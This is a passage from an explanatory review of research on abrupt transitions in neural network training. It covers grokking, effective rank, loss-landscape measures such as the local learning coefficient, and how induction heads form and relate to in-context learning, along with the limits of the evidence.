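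The median lag between onset and compression was 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as the networks took to reach onset. The lag depends on how much of the fall must be complete in step 3. The right-hand column of this table shows the lags for an exponential fall, in which the distance to the final value shrinks by 63 per cent every 8,000 steps.

| Share of the fall required | Median lag on addition | Lag for an exponential fall |
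|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11,500 | 12,900 |
| 90% | 18,000 | 18,400 |
| 95% | 24,750 | 24,000 |

The close match suggests a gradual decline with a long tail. An exponential decline is fastest at its start, so these lags could have appeared even if compression was well under way at onset. The lags also cannot be negative, because the audit checks for compression only after onset.

For this reason, Truong also reports how much of the fall was complete by onset:

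(initial rank − onset rank) / (initial rank − final rank).

An embedding that goes from 50 to 40 by onset and to 10 by the end has completed a 0.25 share of its compression by onset. This share was 0.87 for the transformer without layer normalisation, 0.66 for the feedforward network, and 0.25 for the transformer with layer normalisation. A transformer can complete most of its compression before onset and still take many thousands of steps to finish. In a separate set of transformer runs without layer normalisation, the median lag was about 27,000 steps.

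The layer-normalisation result comes from a few seeds and runs of at most 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The cause of the effect is unknown. Truong suspected that the network compresses later because layer normalisation makes it insensitive to the scale of its inputs. If so, rescaling the embedding's output alone should also delay compression, a prediction fixed before the experiment. But with this change, 90 per cent of the compression still came before onset.

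### Three other timings

The first version of Sivasankar's preprint on modular addition reported periodic structure that seemed to appear 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking, but Sivasankar no longer supports that finding. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) replaces that version, withdraws its claims that the structure causes and predicts grokking, and calls its significance test degenerate. The new version does not re-examine modular addition.

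Sivasankar studies multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113 in 60 two-layer transformers. For each hidden unit in one layer, Sivasankar averages the activation over all inputs with the same answer, then finds the wave frequency that best describes how this average varies across answers. The score is the share of units that have the most common frequency, rescaled to be 0 when every frequency has an equal share and 1 when all units share one frequency. Sivasankar counts the units as synchronised once the score has stayed at 0.5 or above for 500 steps. Computing the score requires less knowledge than computing restricted loss, but it still requires a suitable order for listing the answers.

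Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 2 by 6, the second and third powers, gives the fifth power, 5, because the exponents add. Multiplication therefore works like addition on a six-hour clock. With the numbers in this order, the units' averages can form waves that look scrambled in the usual order from 1 to 6.

The order of the answers was enough to change whether synchronisation came before or after onset. These are average times for the runs that synchronised:

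| Modulus | Answers in order of powers | Answers in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 steps before onset | 2,311 steps after |
| 97 | 1,237 steps before | 1,327 steps after |
| 113 | 405 steps before | 2,306 steps after |

Both columns come from the same activations in the same networks. Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold, because even untrained networks score higher when the answers are in order of powers. When Sivasankar instead required an equal rise above the untrained level, that order still reached it first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each modulus.

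Synchronisation's lead over onset is weaker evidence. For modulus 113, synchronisation came at or after onset in 7 of 20 runs. Every network also memorised its training examples before it grokked, and the average lead over onset was longer for memorisation than for synchronisation. Any measure that changes while a network fits its training set will therefore change before grokking, whether or not it responds to the circuit.

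The main competing claim about rank is that low-rank structure appears at onset. According to Truong, Yunis and colleagues (2024) found in *Approaching Deep Learning Through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* that validation loss dropped just as low-rank solutions appeared in all the weight matrices. Truong presents the long lag as a correction to this result, but the two findings are compatible if rank falls quickly around onset and then continues to fall slowly.

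*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that neither grokking nor low-rank weights occurred without enough weight decay. Weight decay could therefore cause both without either causing the other. The paper also reports that a range of larger, practical networks tended towards lower effective rank, so a fall in effective rank alone does not indicate a sudden transition.

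Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues looked for loops instead in *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026). They treated each number's row in the embedding table as a point and used persistent homology, which connects all points closer together than some distance. As that distance grows, a loop may appear and later fill in. The loop's persistence is the difference between the distance at which it appears and the distance at which it fills in. A hundred points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a loop at a distance of 0.06 that lasts until about 1.7. Loops among randomly scattered points usually fill in soon after they appear.

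Tang and colleagues trained transformers and feedforward networks on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197. In the transformers trained on the largest modulus, the longest persistence stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the models generalised. When they shuffled at least 20 per cent of the training labels, the transformer did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the link between accuracy and persistence largely disappeared.

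The topological measures changed about 1,000 steps after accuracy in the transformers, but at almost the same time in the feedforward networks, based on the delay at which changes in the measures best matched changes in accuracy. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the transformers' delay is only two intervals. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports a sharp rise in persistence at the transition, far above the level for random points.

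Persistence of loops suits modular addition because that task has a circular structure, so it is a less general measure than it seems. On handwritten digits, Tang and colleagues found that it increased only slowly and noisily, with no dominant loop.

### Why the timings cannot be ranked

| Study | What the date marks | Network and task | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivasankar | Agreement between units reaches 0.5 | Transformer, multiplication | 405 to 1,960 steps before onset |
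| Yunis and colleagues | Low-rank weights appear | Networks that grok | At onset |
| Tang and colleagues | Changes in topology best match changes in accuracy | Transformer, addition | About 1,000 steps after |
| Tang and colleagues | The same | Feedforward, addition | At about the same time |
| Truong | Effective rank completes 90% of its remaining fall | Feedforward, addition and multiplication | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after |

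Training steps are not comparable across the studies in this table, so it does not establish a sequence in which units synchronise, rank starts to fall, a loop forms and then the embedding compresses. Sivasankar's networks for modulus 113 reached onset between steps 2,500 and 3,300, while Tang and colleagues' transformers for modulus 197 took roughly 15,000 to 45,000 steps, depending on the amount of training data.

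The dates also mark different parts of a change, which matters as much here as it does for accuracy. If the exponential fall in the earlier table starts at onset, it is steepest at onset, half complete after 5,500 steps and 90 per cent complete after 18,400.

Measures with similar names can also behave differently. Tang and colleagues estimated local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which nearby activations spread out. It rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation and fell sharply to about 5 at onset. The fall resembles compression without the long lag, though it was measured in the transformer's second-layer activations rather than its embedding. Local intrinsic dimension is also defined differently from effective rank. Points spaced evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2 but a local intrinsic dimension of 1, because each point has neighbours only along the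 curve.

A fair comparison would compute all of these measures on the same checkpoints of the same runs and date each change by the same rule, such as when it is halfway complete. Truong proposes such an experiment but has not carried it out. The order of the changes alone would not show which caused which. Testing that requires controlling the geometry during training.

### Late loss of generalisation

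A network's test accuracy can also fall long after it has grokked. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps. They multiplied its starting weights by eight and used no weight decay. Test accuracy rose rapidly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about 1 million and then fell to about 50 per cent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Guessing among ten digits would give 10 per cent, although the abstract describes the fall as a collapse "back to chance".

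Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking, and also report it in a small transformer trained on modular addition. The training data stayed the same, unlike in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments. In the digit network, modest weight decay reduced the collapse to a slight drop. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a network trained with weight decay would lose its ability to generalise.

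They looked for signs of the collapse in the weights alone. For each weight matrix W with N rows, they computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values divided by N. They then fitted a power law to the largest eigenvalues, with the density at size x proportional to x^(−α). According to the theory they used, α is close to 2 in a layer that generalises as well as possible and below 2 in an overfitted one.

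Their other measure detects "correlation traps", which are eigenvalues that lie far above the range expected for a random matrix even after all the entries of a weight matrix are shuffled. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the entries. For a large square matrix of independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly all eigenvalues lie below 4. Adding 0.3 to every entry of a 200 × 200 matrix of this kind would raise one eigenvalue to about 20, and shuffling would not remove it.

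| Digit network | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α, no weight decay | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Traps in first layer, no weight decay | 0 | 0 | 7.5 on average |
| Traps in first layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The traps distinguish the collapse from the earlier period of low test accuracy, unlike the share of inactive neurons, which rose through both. But traps also appeared with weight decay, when accuracy barely dropped, so their presence does not show how badly a network is damaged. The exponent α is harder to interpret, because it averaged 2.9 at peak accuracy, not the predicted 2, and in the modular addition network it rose during the collapse instead of falling. Prakash and Martin also found many layers with α below 2 in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, but they did not show that those models generalise worse as a result.

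### The local learning coefficient

Effective rank, loops and eigenvalues describe the weights or activations themselves. The local learning coefficient describes how the loss behaves around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that of the solution w\*. As ε becomes small, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A network with two weights is enough to show how it differs from a count of weights:

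| Loss near w\* = (0, 0) | Nearby settings with loss below ε | λ | Volume left when ε is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of area πε | 1 | 1% |
| w₁² | A strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | ½ | 10% |
| w₁⁴ | A strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ | 32% |

All three have two weights, but the second weight has no effect on the loss in the last two rows. In the last row, the first weight can also move further before the loss rises noticeably. A solution with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that its weights can be set less precisely.

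Singular learning theory connects this number to transitions. For n training examples, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose that one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 50. The simpler solution wins until n reaches about 49,000, and the more accurate one wins after that. The theory therefore predicts abrupt changes as data accumulates. Whether gradient descent follows the same rule is the missing link that Kosoy identified.

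Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the coefficient by sampling:

1. Start from the checkpoint w\*.
2. Take many small steps that combine the loss gradient, random noise and a pull back towards w\*.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited and subtract the loss at w\*.
4. Multiply the difference by n / log n, the same factor that sets the strength of the gradient relative to the noise in step 2.

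For the loss w₁² + w₂², the average rise in loss is log n / n if the pull is weak, so the estimate is 1, as in the table. For w₁⁴, the rise is a quarter as large. The theory assumes that w\* is a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually is not one. The noisy steps may then find settings with a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. The estimate also depends on the step size and the strength of the pull, so researchers need to keep both fixed when comparing checkpoints.

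### Stages and individual heads

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Hoogland and colleagues tested their developmental approach by tracking the coefficient in two small transformers. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient's curve levelled off, then looked for changes in structure and behaviour in each stage. One transformer, a language model with two attention layers, first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer common phrases. It then developed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads. The other learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. Its coefficient fell substantially in later stages, so by this measure a network can become simpler as it learns.

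The stages agree with other measurements, which is suggestive because the coefficient does not require specifying induction heads or any other structure in advance. But Hoogland and colleagues matched the stages to developments after training, when they could look for one to fit each stage. And like the states in Hu and colleagues' hidden Markov model, these stages can have boundaries even if the change is gradual.

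A single coefficient for the whole network cannot show which part changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. For the weight-refined version, they vary only one attention head's weights during sampling. For the data-refined version, they measure the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

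In a two-layer language model, the heads' curves diverged gradually during training, and heads with similar functions ended up with similar curves. Heads with higher coefficients tended to memorise more multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. Those with lower coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. On code, disturbing the multigram heads in one layer raised the loss much less than disturbing the induction heads did. The analysis also revealed a previously undescribed circuit for multigrams.

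This is good evidence that the coefficient can distinguish parts of a network without a test designed for each one. Researchers still had to examine the heads to find out what each group did. The estimates also take a lot of computation, and this evidence comes from a very small model.

### Diffuse changes and many small transitions

The developmental approach is most useful if important behaviours form in a manageable number of distinct events. A behaviour might instead form through slight changes to most of the weights, or through so many small transitions that no overall measure detects them. A coefficient for the whole network can hide small transitions, just as the average loss can. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that language models learn many discrete skills, which together produce a smooth loss curve because models need some skills much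 more often than others.

This objection is especially serious for safety. A harmful behaviour that appears on one input in a million has almost no effect on the average loss, so a coefficient based on that loss could miss it even if it formed abruptly.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their 2023 proposal, and their working hypothesis did not require every structure to form in a transition. Proponents can give a more practical reply using the refined coefficients, because a change that is tiny in the whole network may be large for one head or on one kind of text. The heads' gradual divergence also suggests that the coefficient can be informative when there is no abrupt change.

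But researchers can use the data-refined version on a rare behaviour only if they already know which inputs to examine, which removes much of the advantage of a general measure. The weight-refined version avoids that choice, but it works best when a single component changes substantially. The heads in Wang, Hoogland and colleagues' model had distinguishable functions, so their results don't show whether the method would detect a behaviour spread thinly across hundreds of heads.

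## What happens inside a model when induction heads form?

The formation of induction heads is the best-understood sudden transition in language models. Researchers know how the circuit works and can measure how strongly each attention head acts as an induction head at each checkpoint. They have also changed the architecture and the training process to see whether the associated ability changes with the circuit.

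### The circuit on a short sequence

Suppose that a model has read the tokens A B C A B. If the pattern continues, the next token is C. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position so far. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value the head brings forward. Two heads in different layers can use this to predict C:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and records what it was.
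2. At the final B, a head in a later layer uses a query that matches the record "preceded by B".
3. The later head copies the token at the matching position, which raises the score of C as the next token.

| Position | Token | Record left by the earlier head | Match for the final B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | no |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | yes |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |
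| 5 | B | preceded by A | no |

If the match at position 3 scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, the later head puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97 per cent, of its attention on position 3. The later head is the induction head, and the earlier one is the previous-token head. The circuit works for any tokens, including combinations the model has never seen. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this circuit, because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output.

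Some models achieve the same result with a different mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that in GPT-2, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the later head, which then attends to the token after that copy.

### Scoring a head

To find induction heads, researchers show the model a random sequence of tokens twice. The sequence has no meaning, so knowledge of common phrases cannot help predict the second copy. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens r₁ to r₅₀ followed by the same tokens again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. A head's induction score is

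S = (1/50) Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁),

where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the share of attention that the head gives, from the repeated token, to the token that followed its first occurrence. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.01.

Olsson and colleagues use nearly the same measure, which they call the prefix-matching score. They also require an induction head to copy, meaning that it raises the output score of the token it attends to. This requirement excludes a few heads in their larger models that attend to the right place but lower that token's output score.

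### The change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Their in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model with a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500 scores −0.4, which means the additional text lowered its loss by 0.4. The subtraction removes much of the effect of the model's general prediction skill from the score.

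In models with more than one layer, this gain was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion. At a gain of 0.15, the right token is typically about 1.16 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50, and at 0.4 it is about 1.5 times as probable. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same window. The overall loss curve also had a small bump, where the loss briefly fell faster than before. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

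The changes in individual predictions are consistent with how induction heads work. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language would not explain why that prediction got worse.

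The shared timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. For the larger models, Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, mostly at doublings of the step count. In the runs with a constant batch size, only the checkpoint at about 4.3 billion tokens falls inside the window. The small models had a checkpoint every 50 steps, but they changed earlier, between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, and their learning rate rose until 1.5 billion. Olsson and colleagues say that the window does not correspond to a scheduled change in training, but in the small models it partly overlaps with this rise in the learning rate.

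They also point out that the two changes could have a common cause. If the models learned to combine layers at this point, several mechanisms that need two layers could form at the same time, and induction heads might account for only part of the gain.

### How strong the evidence is at each size

Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their evidence separately for small and large models. Attention-only models lack the layers of neurons (MLPs) that ordinary transformers have between their attention layers.

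| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with neurons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The strong grades are based mainly on ablation. In the small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the change to the end of training. In models that also have neurons, the heads and neurons can interact, so the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret.

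Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models and instead gave examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, including heads that copy random sequences and also match words across English, French and German. In a made-up sorting task, another such head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than repeat text, but three chosen heads cannot show how much in-context learning induction heads account for. A "medium" rating seems generous for the evidence that they account for most of it in large models.

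The score could also miss later changes in how a model learns from context. It stayed near 0.4 after the window, and a two-layer model gained about as much as the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens of a text. As a model's loss at token 50 falls, gaining another 0.4 probably becomes harder and may require new mechanisms.

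### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues also tested the link by building the previous-token step into the architecture. In an ordinary head, the key at position j is kⱼ. In their "smeared-key" models, each head uses

σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets the number α and the function σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0.1, the key at C in A B C A B is nine-tenths the key of the preceding B. A head at the second B can then find C without help from an earlier layer.

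If induction heads produce the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the jump too, and two-layer models with smeared keys might show it sooner. Both happened, and in each case induction heads formed at the same time as the jump. Olsson and colleagues say that in-context learning also formed earlier in larger models, but they present smeared-key results only for models with one or two layers.

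This is better evidence than the shared timing, because changing one part of the architecture shifted both the heads and the ability. It shows that the previous-token step was holding back the transition in these models. But smeared keys make it easier to use any pair of neighbouring tokens, so they could also help other mechanisms.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why the circuit forms abruptly. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on a small labelling task. Each sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters, whose label the model has to give. Labels are reassigned at random in every sequence, so memorising them does not help.

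With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The model soon reached 50 per cent by choosing between the two labels in the sequence. It stayed there for a while, then quickly improved to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. It also handled new characters and new pairs of labels, so it had learned a general method.

Singh and colleagues then used a technique they call clamping. They fixed part of the computation at its correct result from the first training step and let the model learn the rest. Unlike ablating part of a finished checkpoint, clamping shows how having to learn that part affects training. They fixed activations instead of weights because networks with different starting weights store the same information along different directions.

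| Part supplied throughout training | Part left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
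| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential fall |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

They conclude that three parts have to develop together: the first-layer step, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. The division into three rests partly on their reading of the curves' shapes. Supplying the first-layer step also made the remaining task slightly easier than in a normal network, because it kept apart two kinds of information that the model usually has to separate itself. But the main pattern also appeared with other starting weights.

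The parts also help explain why the data affects the timing. When Singh and colleagues added more kinds of character, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. Adding more labels slowed copying much more than matching. Either change delayed the whole transition, so without clamping the two causes would have looked alike.

### How gradual parts make a sharp total

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a model in which success depends on the product of three parts. In a version with one number for each part, the loss is

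L = ½(1 − abc)².

Training is complete when a, b and c all equal 1. Even if each part improved at a steady pace, the total would lag behind, because three half-finished parts give a product of only 0.125. Gradient descent makes the lag worse. The speed at which a changes is

(1 − abc) × bc,

so a hardly moves while b and c are small. If all three start at 0.1, following the gradient continuously gives these values:

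| Time | Each part | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The product takes half the available time to reach 1 per cent of its target, and most of the rise then happens between times 8 and 10. If b and c are clamped at 1, the speed of a is 1 − a, so a changes fastest at the start and reaches 0.97 by time 3.4, with no plateau. Nanda and colleagues suspected the same effect in modular addition.

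A sudden jump in a progress measure does not mean that the component it tracks must be learned abruptly. In normal training, the components speed up late because each depends on the others. Singh and colleagues scored copying at successive checkpoints of an ordinary run, supplying perfect matching at each one, and that score also jumped. Only clamping showed that copying could develop smoothly by itself.

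### Several heads with overlapping roles

All eight heads in the trained model's second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. Removing the strongest one cut accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect.

Singh and colleagues also tested each head alone by removing the other seven. The strongest head was right 98 per cent of the time, and another reached 75 per cent. Without the strongest head, the remaining seven also reached about 98 per cent. The heads' contributions add up, but the task needs only some of them. The induction heads received input from three previous-token heads in the first layer, some of which fed several induction heads.

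Extra heads made learning faster. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one second-layer head from the start of training, the model always learned the task eventually, but the transition came later. They found mixed evidence on whether each new head forms to correct the mistakes of earlier heads.

### What sets the timing

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified transformer on a minimal task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They prove that the model's weights move within only 19 dimensions during training, and find in experiments that 3 of these account for the induction head forming. The time this takes grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context would roughly quadruple it.

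*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that an equation using batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens repeat and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. This fits how induction heads work, since they help only if what followed a token before is likely to follow it again.

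If repetition causes induction heads to form, training without useful repetition should prevent them from forming. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes earlier work on a language model with 3 million parameters, in which weighting some tokens more or less in the loss could speed up, delay or prevent their formation. The paper extends this idea to models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out of the loss the tokens that copying would predict, so that researchers can study more abstract in-context learning separately.

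### In-context learning can fade

An ability that appears suddenly may not last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial tasks that they could solve either from context or from associations stored in their weights. In-context learning appeared first, but the models later came to rely on stored associations instead, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

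Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the change inside a two-layer model. They used the character task again, but each of 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training. They then swapped the two labels in a test sequence to see which strategy the model relied on. The model gives the swapped label if it learns from context and the label from training if it relies on memory.

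The model at first followed the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, this strategy coexisted with one based on memory, which was dominant by the end. Even then, the model combined memory with context. It recalled which label belonged to the character, then found that label in the sequence and copied it. When the right label was missing from the sequence, its performance was barely above chance.

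The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. When the researchers gave earlier checkpoints the final second-layer weights, the models behaved much as before, except during the initial plateau. The first-layer heads did change: they went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. When the researchers froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the model's behaviour stopped changing.

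The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer and share the second. The shared layer helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if the model later abandons it. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new model stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when given second-layer weights from a model that had finished switching to the memory-based strategy. Second-layer weights from a model trained only on the memory-based strategy also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Later weights had apparently become too specialised.

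To represent this, the researchers extended their product model so that the two strategies share two parts and each has one part of its own. The memory-based strategy's own part takes longer to learn because it has more dimensions, but it reaches a lower loss. A penalty discourages keeping both strategies. In simulations, the strategy that is learned faster appears first and then fades.

The model suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as the competing strategy. Singh and colleagues had been using different drawings of the same character in the context and the question. When they switched to identical drawings, which are easier to match, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model. These results come from artificial data, though. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, the in-context learning score did not fade.

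### The shift to function-vector heads

Some induction heads in language models take on another role. "In-context learning" often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", where the right answer is "late". Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which output a compact representation of the task.

To score a head as a function-vector head, they first average its output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer show the task, and insert the head's average output. The score is

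f(shuffled prompt, with the average inserted)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y],

where f(…)[y] is the model's output for the right answer y. A high score means that the head's usual output helps the model perform the task even without useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry task information, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, they overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating the strongest induction heads can also remove function-vector heads.

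Researchers separated the effects by removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on few-example tasks about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either type had similar effects.

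The result depends on the definition of in-context learning. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' comparison of tokens 50 and 500, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. This provides some of the large-model ablation evidence that Olsson and colleagues lacked, but only for that measure. It gives little support to the idea that induction heads are the main cause of learning from examples in fully trained models.

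Induction heads and function-vector heads also form at different times. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and their scores rose sharply. Function-vector scores began rising gradually at around step 16,000. Accuracy on few-example tasks started to improve when the induction heads appeared and continued to rise throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints, so these timings are approximate.

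Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. These heads may also have come to perform several functions at once, which would lower their induction scores even if they still performed induction. That explanation fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores, although the stepping-stone account doesn't explain where those heads come from either. Preventing induction heads from forming would test more directly whether function-vector heads need them.

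## When can a jump be attributed to one internal change?

Induction heads form at about the same time that in-context learning improves, and many other internal changes happen close to a jump in ability. This timing has at least four possible explanations. The internal change may cause the jump. A third factor, such as the data or the learning-rate schedule, may cause both. The change may be a by-product of the mechanism that produces the ability. Or the jump may depend on many changes, only one of which the researcher measured.

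These explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers interfere with the change during training:

| Explanation | If they block the change | If they install it early |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the jump | The jump comes late or never | The jump comes sooner, unless something else is still missing |
| A third factor causes both | The jump comes on time | The jump comes on time |
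| It is a by-product | The jump comes on time | The jump comes on time |
| Many changes contribute | The jump is later or smaller | The jump comes slightly sooner, if at all |

The middle two rows look the same, so telling them apart takes a different experiment. If the internal change is a by-product of the jump, it should shift with the jump no matter how researchers shift the jump. If a third factor causes both, one can change without the other, provided researchers find something that influences only one of them.

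A change can also be necessary for a jump without determining when the jump happens. In Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, induction required attention to the previous token, but supplying that attention from the first step left the loss curve much the same. Researchers can block a change to test whether the jump needs it, and install it early to test whether its absence was delaying the jump.

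### Why coming first is not enough

An event that reliably happens early in training, such as memorisation before grokking, will precede any later jump, whether or not it contributes to the jump. Checking whether the event also happens in runs that never jump is therefore more informative than showing that it came first.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) measures how curved the loss is around a network's current weights. The method updates those weights on two batches of examples in each order and compares the resulting weights, which differ only where the loss is curved. In small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97, this measure began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation in all 12 runs that grokked. But it also grew 30- to 50-fold on two operations that the networks never generalised on, so growing curvature is not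 enough to produce grokking.

Researchers can test a suspected third factor by varying it. One case concerns how much a language model's word probabilities help to predict the time people spend reading each word. In Pythia, these predictions of reading time improve until about 2 billion training tokens and then worsen, although the loss keeps falling. Specialised attention heads, including induction heads, form at around the same point, so the amount of training text alone might explain both changes.

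In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes to vary how many tokens a model had processed by the time its attention heads formed. In three of four sets of reading data, the best match moved with the heads instead of staying at 2 billion tokens, so the token count is an unlikely cause. Another factor could still explain both changes. For example, the heads and the best match might both depend on how far the loss has fallen.

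### What ablating a finished model shows

Ablating a component in a finished model tests whether the model uses it now, not whether the model needed it to learn. A model may depend on a component even though training would have found another solution without it. Later layers may also have adapted to the component's output, so removing it disrupts them even if it contributes nothing useful. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares such a component to the human tailbone, a leftover that the rest of the system has adapted to.

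The opposite error is also possible, because a structure may be essential for a while and then no longer be needed. Chen and colleagues cite work by Ranadive and colleagues, who found that neurons' selective responses were necessary only early in training. Ablating the same neurons at the end of training would not reveal their earlier role.

Aoyama and Wilcox tried both approaches and got different results. They first removed attention heads one at a time from models that had already passed the transition. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model at 2 billion tokens, removing heads with high induction scores tended to improve the match with one set of reading times. In GPT-2 models with one or two layers, this relationship was mostly reversed. They then used a penalty during pretraining to suppress the formation of specialised heads, and the later decline in the match became milder.

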